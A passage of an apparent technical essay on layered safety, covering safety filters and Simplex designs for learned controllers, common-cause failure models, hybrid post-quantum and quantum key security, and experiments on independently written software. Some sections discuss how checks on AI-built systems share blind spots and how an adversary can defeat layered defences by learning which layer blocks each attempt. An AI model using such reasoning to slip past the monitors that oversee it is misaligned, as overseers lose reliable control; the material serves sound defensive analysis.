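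The theorem describes a controller that reacts continuously, but a computer acts in steps. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple model in which the controller sets the velocity directly. It proves that acting in steps weakens the guarantee by an amount that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

### Reachability checks and shields

When engineers can't find a formula for the safe set, the decision module can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the machine could be in during a given period, allowing for uncertainty in the measurements and commands. Suppose the sensors show a gap of 30 ± 0.5 metres and a speed of 15 ± 0.2 metres per second. After another 0.1 seconds at constant speed, the gap will be between 27.98 and 29.02 metres. At 15.2 metres per second, the highest speed in the measured range, the vehicle needs 22.3 metres to stop, so the backup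 can wait for at least one more period.

Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for most nonlinear machines. The algorithm that Musau and colleagues used encloses the set in boxes, which often cover extra space as well. If the boxes avoid every obstacle, so does the car. If a box touches an obstacle, the car might still have missed it, in which case the switch was unnecessary. The boxes fit more tightly when the algorithm has more computing time.

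A proof that the path is clear for the next two seconds covers only those two seconds. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore extend the computation until it adds no new states. The computed set is then forward invariant, and the guarantee has no time limit. But rounding errors build up during the computation and can keep it from reaching that point.

Shields do a similar job for rules about sequences of events, such as "after the lift door opens, the robot waits three steps before it enters". The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and supplies a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states. An algorithm marks the states that break the rule, then keeps marking states from which the surroundings could force the robot into a marked one, until it finds no more. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that could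 lead to a marked state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) stresses that a shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works inside. A shield's main drawback is that somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safety filters from shields because filters work on the machine's original, often continuous, states and need no finite simplification of them.

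### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues removed the need for a proven backup. In their variant, the trained controller outputs a command, and a second controller, which may also be an unverified network, extends it into a plan. For a car, the plan might be to carry out the command, steer to the side of the road and stop. The decision module simulates the plan or computes the set of states it could reach. If the plan is safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise it discards the plan and carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

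The proof is by induction. The machine starts with a safe stored plan, and the module only replaces one safe plan with another, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. This holds "regardless of the outputs" of both controllers, and also if one of them crashes or takes too long, since the stored plan is still there.

A useless decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency. The trained controller keeps control at every step if it outputs only commands from which a safe plan exists, and if the planner and the decision module are good enough to find and accept such plans. In one simulation, neural networks flew fifteen F-16s across a circle at the same time. Two collided when the networks had full control, but with Black-Box Simplex all fifteen stayed 1,500 feet apart.

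### What the theorems assume

All these designs lead to a theorem of the same form. For every sequence of commands from the trained controller, a machine that starts in the safe set stays in it, provided that:

- the model of the dynamics covers the way the machine really moves, including disturbances such as wind;
- the estimate of the machine's state is correct to within a stated error;
- the monitor and the backup finish their work in time;
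- the actuators deliver what the safety layer commands.

The theorem needs no estimate of how often the trained controller errs. If leaving the safe set is the only way to cause harm, then

P(harm) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

The right-hand side is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails. Four assumptions that each fail with probability 0.001 give a bound of 0.004, whether or not they fail independently.

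Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee is invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. One remedy is to put the uncertainty into the model. If the road may be wet and the brakes may deliver anything between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, the filter has to assume 4. The assumed stopping distance rises from 21.75 to about 31.1 metres, so the vehicle brakes more than 9 metres sooner, even when the road is dry.

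### A sensor that reads 5 metres too long

The filter in the example acts when the sensor shows 23.75 metres. If the sensor reads 5 metres too long, the true gap at that moment is 18.75. The vehicle covers 3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 15.75 metres for braking. It reaches the obstacle at speed *v*, where

v² = 15² − 2 × 6 × 15.75 = 36

It therefore hits the obstacle at 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h.

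A second filter might take its distance from the same sensor, even if a different team wrote it in a different programming language and proved it correct separately. It would also wait until the reading is 23.75 metres, and the vehicle would again hit the obstacle at 6 metres per second. One faulty sensor would make both layers fail, but both proofs would remain valid because each covers only the case where the distance is right.

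A second filter with its own accurate sensor acts at a true gap of 23.75 metres, while the faulty sensor still shows 28.75, and the vehicle stops 2 metres short of the obstacle. If engineers combine the two sensors, the vehicle has to act on the shorter reading. If both filters used the average instead, the error would be 2.5 metres, braking would start at a true gap of 21.25 metres, and the vehicle would still hit the obstacle at about 2.4 metres per second.

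Engineers could instead write the proof to allow for sensor errors of up to 5 metres, and set braking to start when the reading falls to 28.75 metres. A single sensor would then be enough, unless its error exceeded 5 metres or it missed the obstacle altogether.

Separate sensors don't guarantee independent estimates, either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, describes a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and by the time the error is discovered the robot may be too close to stop. If two filters with different cameras both get their estimate of the scene from such a model, both miss the obstacle. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure when one model both predicts the future and chooses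 or scores the actions.

### When two sound layers conflict

A key combiner can take in ten secrets and output one key, but a vehicle's ten safety layers share one set of brakes, so its designers must decide which command the brakes follow.

Two filters that both monitor the road ahead are easy to combine. The vehicle follows the harder braking command, because more braking is never worse when the obstacle is in front. One working filter is then enough, but false alarms add up. If each filter brakes needlessly once in a thousand hours, the vehicle does so nearly twice in a thousand hours.

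The rule fails when the dangers are in different directions. Suppose that one filter handles an obstacle ahead and requires *a* ≤ −4, while another handles a truck close behind and requires *a* ≥ −2. An engineer can prove each filter correct on its own, because some command always satisfies it, but no command satisfies both. If the filters run in series, the last one determines the final command. The vehicle hits the obstacle if the rear filter runs last and weakens the braking to −2, and the truck hits the vehicle if the front filter runs last and sets the braking to −4.

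Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible in a given state if one command satisfies them all. They observe that most barrier function theory covers only a single constraint, while most real machines have several. Their test multiplies each constraint by a weight of zero or more and adds the results, with the weights chosen so that the command cancels out. If this can produce a false inequality, the constraints conflict. For example, if the command is *a*, the constraints −4 − *a* ≥ 0 and *a* + 2 ≥ 0 add up to −2 ≥ 0, which is false.

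They also prove that upper and lower limits on several quantities, such as a drone's height and sideways position, never conflict if the controls can influence each quantity separately. But this result assumes actuators of unlimited strength. A real drone's rotors might accelerate it by at most 12 metres per second squared in total. Holding its height against gravity uses 9.8 of that, which leaves 6.9 for sideways motion, because the two accelerations are at right angles and combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If avoiding a wall takes 8, the drone can't avoid it while holding its height.

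The cleanest solution is to put all the constraints into one filter and prove that they are compatible throughout the safe set. In the truck example, this would mean slowing down earlier, before the two limits cross. When no such proof exists, the designer has to rank the constraints in advance and let the filter relax the least important one. Either way, people who designed their layers separately now have to account for each other's constraints, which partly removes the separation that was supposed to keep the layers from sharing mistakes.

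### Controllers trained with a filter active

If a controller learns by trial and error while a filter corrects its mistakes, it may never learn to avoid them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examined how often this happens by training 880 controllers in simulation. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock one spacecraft with another, in two and in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The researchers trained each variant with ten random seeds, and tested every trained controller 100 times with the filter on and off. Some variants also penalised the controller slightly during training whenever the filter intervened.

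For one widely used learning algorithm and one Simplex-type filter, the average success rates were:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes come to depend on the filter. Within the same variant, some controllers came to rely on it and others did not, depending on the random seed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Across all the experiments, the controllers that most consistently performed well with the filter off had trained without a filter and with a penalty for breaking the safety rules.

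Yang and colleagues found a similar drop. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls in 1,000 random layouts. Controllers trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, which was worse than the 51.4% for controllers that never had a filter. When the researchers also penalised unsafe commands during training, success was 99.0% with the filter and 92.7% without.

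Oh and colleagues prove that a controller which trains and runs with the same perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best safe controller. A perfect filter changes a command only if that command would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. In their model, the reward depends on the command the filter passes on. A dangerous command and its corrected version therefore earn the same reward, so training gives the controller no reason to prefer the safe one.

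Leaving the filter out of training has costs too. In *FAITH* (2026), controllers that trained without experiencing the filter's corrections did worse at their task and were slightly less safe, possibly because they output more unsafe commands. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and in deployment, so that the controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. (In both of these papers the filter is itself a trained model.)

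The safety theorems hold for any controller, so these results don't contradict them. But the results matter to anyone who counts the controller as a layer, because a controller with a success rate of 38.7% on its own gives little protection if the filter fails. The best approach seems to be to train with the filter, penalise interventions, and measure the controller with the filter off. In Yang's experiment, the penalty did not reduce performance with the filter on, but in the two-dimensional docking task it lowered success from 0.92 to 0.73, so designers have to check the trade-off for each machine.

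### Compared with key combiners

The theorems for hybrid encryption and for safety layers both apply however the untrusted part behaves, and neither kind assumes that failures are independent. They differ in which parts must keep working for the guarantee to hold.

With a robust combiner, either source can make up for the other's failure, but Simplex is asymmetric. As long as the decision module, the backup and their sensors work, the system stays safe whatever the network outputs. If they fail, even a flawless network may not keep the system safe, because a faulty decision module can overrule a good command and hand control to a backup that steers into a wall. Black-Box Simplex is even more asymmetric, since it tolerates the failure of both controllers but relies completely on the module that checks their plans.

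A surviving key source also doesn't have to act, because its secret is already in the session key. The protection works even if nobody learns that the other source has failed. But a surviving safety layer has to detect the danger, choose a response and carry it out in time. In the braking example, a filter with perfect software and an accurate sensor still fails if its command reaches the brakes 0.2 seconds late, because the vehicle travels 3 metres in that time and has only 2 metres to spare.

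When something looks wrong during key exchange, the system can simply produce no key, which stops the service but leaks no secret. Operators who fall back to PQC alone give up part of this protection. A car can often stop safely by pulling over, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-crossing circles until a human can step in, which works only while the fuel lasts. Unlike a secrecy proof, which can allow the protocol to abort, a safety proof for an aircraft therefore has to show that a safe course of action exists at every moment.

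Two safety layers have to fail during the same dangerous episode to cause an accident, and a flaw found after the vehicle has stopped can't undo the stop. Hybrid encryption lacks this advantage, because an attacker who records traffic today can decrypt it if both key sources break within the next thirty years, even if they break ten years apart.

Adding a layer also carries different risks in the two systems. An extra secret in a sound combiner can make the connection less reliable, but it doesn't weaken the key as long as the secret is unrelated to the others. An extra safety filter can conflict with the existing ones and cause an accident that no filter would have caused alone.

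Finally, cryptographers have an exact definition of a secret key, based on the guessing game. That definition can miss attacks, as the one with swapped key identifiers showed, but the whole field uses the same few definitions, so a gap found by one group warns everyone else. "Safe" has no such general definition. Every machine needs its own specification, and the proof covers only what is in that specification. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. A filter could enforce that rule perfectly while both aircraft flew into a hillside. Two filters built by separate teams from the same specification would both allow this crash, even if they had separate sensors, computers and code.

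## Probability models of layers with shared causes

If a specification leaves out hillsides, both filters built from it will fail there, however carefully the two teams work. Simple probability models can estimate how much such a shared flaw adds to the risk, even when it is rarely triggered.

### One shared cause

Suppose two safety filters protect a vehicle, and an accident happens only if both fail in the same dangerous episode. A shared cause, such as the faulty distance sensor in the braking example, defeats both with probability *c*. The filters also fail for reasons of their own, with probabilities *a* and *b*, and these three events are independent. Both filters then fail in one of two ways. Either the shared cause occurs, or it doesn't and the filters happen to fail separately in the same episode. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

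P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)ab

If *a* and *b* are 10⁻³ and *c* is 10⁻⁴, the result is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The shared cause accounts for 99% of the risk, although each filter is ten times as likely to fail for its own reasons. Improving the filters therefore achieves very little:

| Change to the design | P(both fail) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Make each filter ten times better | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁴ |
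| Add a third filter with the same sensor | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Make the shared cause ten times rarer | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Engineers who test each filter alone would measure a failure probability of about 0.0011, which includes the shared cause. If they multiplied the two measurements, they would get 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the true risk is more than 80 times that. The second filter makes the vehicle about 11 times safer rather than a thousand times.

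Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a formula of the same form for safety assessments. Their *C* represents the assessor's remaining doubts about anything the two channels share, such as the safety requirements. They report that British assessors commonly reject claims that any system's failure probability is below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and that British civil nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the lowest probability to claim for common-cause faults. Such a limit reflects a judgement about how far anyone can trust an argument that no shared flaw remains. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, two channels with *a* = *b* = 10⁻³ have a total failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and two flawless channels would still have one of 10⁻⁵.

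A shared part can give both layers the same class of errors. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checking procedures for satellite data that imported the same table of constants. The developers had guessed what the status codes in a public catalogue meant and got some wrong. Both procedures repeated the mistakes, and no input could have made them disagree about a status code. The developers found the errors only when they went over the data again, because the results "felt thin", and read the catalogue's definitions.

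### The beta-factor model

Engineers rarely know *c* directly. They often have a figure for how frequently a component fails, and they estimate what fraction of those failures has a shared cause. The beta-factor model calls this fraction β. If each component fails with probability *Q*, the shared part is βQ, and each component's own part is (1 − β)Q. For two components with Q = 0.001 and β = 10%,

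P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, leaves out the second term because it is so small. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests the model and proposes a way to derive β.

The model can underestimate the risk when engineers improve a component but keep the old β. Suppose they remove nine tenths of each filter's own faults and leave the shared sensor unchanged. *Q* falls from 0.001 to 0.00019. With β still at 10%, the predicted risk falls to about 0.00002, but the sensor still causes both filters to fail with probability 0.0001. The correct β is now 53%. Reducing the filters' own faults raises β, so a value from older, less reliable equipment is too low.

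The model also assumes that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail, but a bad batch of parts might affect only two components in a group of four. The alpha-factor model allows for this by using the fraction of past failure events that involved one component, two components and so on. If engineers had records of 100 failure events in groups of three, of which 90 involved one component, 7 involved two and 3 involved all three, the factors would be 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. But shared failures are rare, so a single plant seldom has enough records to estimate these factors.

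### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system combines the programs' outputs. Designers hope the teams will make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that such programs should fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate and the programs share no parts.

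Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input *x*. Two teams working separately amount to two independent draws from this population, so both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

An engineer who assumes independence gets the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative.

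Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that a version fails on each of these with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that independence would predict. This is because if the first version fails, the input must be hard, which raises the second version's chance of failing from 0.001 to 0.1.

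Eckhardt and Lee prove that two versions fail independently on average only if θ is the same for practically every input. They compare this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under some conditions and 0.6 under others. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Rare failures are therefore no evidence of independence, which depends on how evenly the failures are spread across the inputs. Software that works on almost every input but fails on a few odd ones has very uneven difficulty.

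Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Two randomly chosen programs fail together with probability 0.0037, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the risk. If the programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0000336.

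Adding more versions also helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, each of the hardest inputs causes a tenth of the programs to fail, and a single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Under independence, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but in the model it takes seventeen.

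Voting can make failure more likely if some inputs cause more than half the programs to fail. Suppose one input in 100,000 causes 60% of programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. A single program then fails with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶, and a majority vote among three fails with probability 6.5 × 10⁻⁶. As the number of programs grows, the vote's failure probability approaches 10⁻⁵, because the majority is nearly always wrong on that input.

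Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same reasoning applies to hardware if the components' failure probability varies with their surroundings. Suppose two sensors each fail with probability 0.05 on freezing days, which make up 2% of the year, and almost never on other days. Each fails on about one day in a thousand. Both fail on the same day with probability 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005, which is 50 times the product of their average failure probabilities, even though neither sensor affects the other.

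The Eckhardt–Lee model explains a pattern but can't supply a number for a new project, because estimating θ would take many programs written for the same task. The model also describes averages over all possible pairs, and a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume a value. Measuring it takes a lot of testing. By their figures, 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. The number grows in proportion, so a limit of one failure in a million demands would require about 4.6 million tests.

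### Different methods with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, for example different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

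A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose a car drives half its hours by day and half by night. Filters that use an ordinary camera miss an obstacle with probability 0.0002 by day and 0.0018 at night. For filters that use a heat-sensing camera, these figures are reversed. Every filter's average miss probability is 0.001, so if misses were independent, any two filters would both miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁶. Two ordinary-camera filters built by separate teams both miss with probability (0.0002² + 0.0018²)/2 = 1.64 × 10⁻⁶. For one filter of each kind, the probability is 0.0002 × 0.0018 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, just over a third of the figure for independent misses.

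If an engineer could establish that the covariance is negative, it would be safe to multiply the two failure probabilities, because the product would overstate the risk that both layers fail. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. Data from Knight and Leveson's experiment showed a positive correlation. An experiment with deliberately planted errors showed a negative one, but Littlewood and colleagues call it contrived.

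Mixing methods is often worthwhile even if the covariance is positive. Since θ_A × θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B², a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the two unmixed pairs, but it can fail together more often than the better unmixed pair. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A, as in the earlier example, and each makes an A program fail with probability 0.1. Method B's programs fail mostly on other inputs, but they also fail on A's hard inputs with probability 0.15. Two A programs then fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, while an A program and a B program fail together with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Dung and Mai's advice to prefer techniques that fail in their own ways therefore holds only if the unusual technique is also reliable enough on the inputs that make the first one fail.

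The arrangement of the layers also matters. If a system needs only one of its five versions to work, and three equally good methods are available for building them, then according to Littlewood and colleagues it is better to split the versions two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one. No such simple rule exists for systems that need two correct versions out of three, and some mixed designs for those systems are worse than designs that use a single method.

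*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. One function gives the probability that the builder makes a certain kind of flaw in a given situation, and another gives the probability that the checker misses it. If both rise with a common difficulty, the covariance can't be negative. The paper argues that two related models also share assumptions learned in training, which determine which problems are hard for them. It proposes testing the models on situations with known flaws and calculating a ratio that is 1 if the failures are independent, above 1 if they coincide more often than independence predicts, and below 1 if less often. This is more practical than the original model because running an AI system a thousand times costs far less than hiring a thousand teams. However, the ratio covers only the kinds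 of flaw the testers thought to include.

### A simple layer that may have no faults

One kind of second layer allows multiplication without any assumption about covariance. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel A, which fails on a random demand with probability p_A, and a channel B so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Let p_B be the probability that B contains at least one fault. If B has none, the system can't fail, because B alone can bring it to a safe state. If B has a fault, they assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. Then

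P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault is settled before the demand arrives, so a hard demand can't change it. If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the bound is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby had in mind the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where a software system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. A neural network with a small, carefully checked monitor has a similar structure.

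Even a formal proof that B meets its specification doesn't establish that it has "no faults", since the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby account for such doubts with *C*, so the bound becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. With their suggested *C* of 10⁻⁵, the example comes to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The value of p_B is also a matter of expert opinion, since a channel either has a fault or doesn't, and there is no frequency to measure. A more sceptical assessor who gave B a 10% chance of containing a fault would get a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper on such two-channel systems by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

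### How much QKD adds to PQC

In *Correlated Failures* (November 2026), Alotaibi and colleagues apply the shared-cause model to hybrid encryption. They list what an attacker might compromise while a key still has to stay secret, and which layer each compromise would expose. A solution to the lattice problems exposes only the PQC key, and a flawed photon detector exposes only the QKD key. A signing key that an attacker steals and uses during the exchange can expose both, as can a compromised computer or a corrupt operator who handles both systems.

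The paper's first theorem concerns joint exposure, the probability that the attacker obtains both keys. With a sound combiner, the attacker's advantage in the guessing game is at most the joint exposure plus a normally negligible cryptographic term. The advantage is also at least roughly the joint exposure, because anyone who holds both keys can compute the session key. The paper's conclusion describes the risk as the product of the two layers' failure probabilities, but the theorem supports this only if the layers fail independently.

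The results are in bits, where *n* bits means a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Ten bits is about one in a thousand, 20 bits is about one in a million, and each further bit halves the risk. The bits in "128-bit encryption" instead describe how much computation an attack would take. Alotaibi and colleagues stress that no cryptanalysis gives the probability that the lattice problems will turn out to be easy.

To measure how strongly the layers fail together, they use

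ρ = (P(both exposed) − pq) / (min(p, q) − pq)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the PQC key and the QKD key are exposed. Independence gives 0. A value of 1 means that whenever the less likely exposure happens, the other happens too. For values in between, the hybrid gains at most −log₂ ρ bits over its stronger layer. If ρ is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, the gain is 10 bits when the weaker layer has 33 bits, and it is still 10 bits when the weaker layer has 100. But ρ has much the same drawback as β. If the layer that is less likely to fail improves, ρ rises, even though the shared parts stay the same.

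The second theorem therefore keeps the shared cause fixed. Joint exposure is again c + (1 − c)ab, where *a* is now the probability that PQC fails for its own reasons and *b* the probability that QKD does. PQC alone fails with probability of at most a + c, and the hybrid fails with probability of at least *c*. Adding QKD therefore divides the risk by at most (a + c)/c, which in bits is

gain from QKD ≤ log₂(1 + a/c)

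This limit does not depend on the quality of the QKD equipment. If the shared cause is as likely as a failure of PQC itself, even flawless QKD equipment can only halve the risk, a gain of one bit. The same limit explains why the second safety filter made the vehicle about 11 times safer when a/c was 10.

Alotaibi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with *a* = 2⁻¹⁰ and *b* = 2⁻²⁰. With no shared cause, the hybrid has 30 bits. A shared cause with probability 2⁻²⁰ lowers this to 20 bits, making exposure about a thousand times more likely. They then compare three architectures. In A, the two layers share authentication, computers and operators, whose compromise probabilities are 2⁻¹², 2⁻¹⁶ and 2⁻¹⁴ respectively. B has separate authentication for QKD, and C also separates the computers and operators almost completely.

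| Architecture | Hybrid security | Chance that both keys are exposed | Gain over PQC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything shared | 11.6 bits | 1 in 3,100 | 2.0 bits |
| B: separate authentication | 13.7 bits | 1 in 13,000 | 3.8 bits |
| C: separate computers and operators too | 30.0 bits | 1 in a billion | 20.0 bits |

The researchers chose these probabilities to illustrate the formula and did not measure them, so the table can't be used to judge how secure any real network is. It does show in which order to remove shared causes. In A, separating the computers and operators but leaving the authentication shared would gain only 0.4 bits, because the largest shared cause would remain. Once the authentication is separate, the operators become the largest shared cause, which is why B is only about four times safer than A.

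The value of QKD also depends heavily on how much the buyer trusts lattice cryptography. If the chance that PQC fails for its own reasons were one in eight instead of one in a thousand, QKD would add about 8.6 bits even in architecture A, since the hybrid would have 11.6 bits and PQC alone only 3. The limit of log₂(1 + a/c) is therefore a strong argument against QKD only for a buyer who trusts the lattice problems more than the staff.

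If PQC fails completely, the hybrid is exactly as secure as the QKD layer, including everything that layer shares with PQC. QKD proofs also allow a small error, and at 10⁻¹⁰ per block of key they can't guarantee more than about 33 bits per block (log₂ 10¹⁰), even for perfect devices. Alotaibi and colleagues contrast this with the 128 bits that people might expect, and calculate that guaranteeing 128 bits would need an error of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, which would slow down key generation. This comparison can mislead. The proof allows about one chance in ten billion that a block falls short of a perfect key, and more computing power doesn't increase that chance. The 33-bit figure doesn't mean that an attacker could find the key in 2³³ guesses, which an ordinary computer could make quickly.

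### Attackers who choose what to compromise

Some real attacks violate the model's assumption that the set of compromised components is independent of the keys. For example, a chip's power consumption might reveal the PQC key only if the key contains an unusual pattern of bits. The compromise then depends on the key, and the theorem no longer applies. The model also treats every compromise as total, so an attacker who learns 40 bits of a 256-bit key counts as knowing all of it. This simplification is cautious, but it means the model can't be used to compare how well different combiners withstand partial leaks.

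Attackers who choose their targets are a more common problem. The model can partly represent them because it allows any correlation between compromises. If an attacker always goes for the operator first, the operator's probability of compromise is higher. But the comparison of architectures keeps the other probabilities fixed when one shared cause disappears, and an attacker who can no longer gain anything by compromising the authentication key will put more effort into the operators. If that raised the probability of compromising them from 2⁻¹⁴ to 2⁻¹², architecture B would have 11.9 bits instead of 13.7, and the gain over A from separate authentication would fall from 2.1 bits to 0.3.

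The models of software failure similarly assume that inputs arrive at random from normal use. In the example where 1% of inputs defeat each version with probability 0.1, an opponent who always supplies one of those inputs raises the probability that both versions fail from 10⁻⁴ to 0.01. An opponent with copies of both programs can search for an input that makes both fail, and any such input will work every time.

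Two filters can both fail on the same input even if their failures are truly independent. Suppose each filter fails on one in a thousand of the 10¹⁸ combinations that six sensors can produce. Both then fail on about 10¹² combinations. An opponent needs to find only one of these, although a car may never meet one by accident.

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) objects to layered defences in general on the grounds that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target its weakest point. A sufficiently capable adversary may therefore get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. The essay's example is a state-level attacker, against whom one highly secure layer would be better than consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software. In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong likewise denies that weak layers amount to defence in depth, comparing them to six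 children standing in a line in front of a tank.

How much the opponent gains depends on the feedback. Suppose each filter lets through one attempt in a thousand. An opponent who learns only whether an attempt succeeded needs about a million tries to get past both. But if the opponent can see which filter stopped an attempt, and can change the features one filter checks without affecting the other, they need only about a thousand tries for each filter, so the total effort is the sum of the two searches instead of their product.

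OscarD also gives the main reply, which is that even a layer unlikely to stop an attack can delay it, reveal it and increase the resources it requires. It is difficult to probe a layer unnoticed if someone is watching. If each try had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, an opponent who needed 2,000 tries would stay undetected with a probability of about two in a billion. The reply is much weaker if the opponent can practise in private. Someone who buys the same model of car can test its filters in a garage for months without alerting anyone. In cryptography, QKD reveals eavesdropping, but an attacker who works on recorded PQC traffic leaves no trace, so on the PQC side a second layer increases the resources an attack requires but gives no warning.

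The added cost can be substantial if the layers have to be attacked separately. Alotaibi and colleagues point out that ρ can even be negative. An attacker with a fixed budget who can afford to break either layer, but not both, makes the two failures nearly exclude each other. Shared causes limit the benefit here too, because such an attacker takes the cheapest route:

cost of attack = the smaller of (cost of PQC + cost of QKD) and (cost of the shared cause)

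Suppose breaking the PQC would cost $1 billion, exploiting QKD's photon detectors would cost $1 million, and bribing an administrator who manages both systems would cost $100,000. The cheapest attack costs $100,000 with or without QKD. If each system had its own administrator, the attacker would have to pay two bribes, and either administrator might report the offer.

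## Experiments on separately written software

The probability models depend on how often separately written programs fail on the same input, which only experiments can measure. This rate matters for safety layers too, because filters and decision modules are programs, and an AI system may have written them.

### Twenty-seven student programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the widely held assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 radar points, worked out fifteen yes-or-no conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined them to decide whether to launch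 an interceptor. It produced 241 yes-or-no values, including intermediate results, and the researchers counted even one wrong value as a failure.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed from program to program so that they would not filter out faults that several programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

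The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would determine how often programs fail together:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

This predicts 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzed the data. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

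Programs written by students who had not taken the same classes still failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

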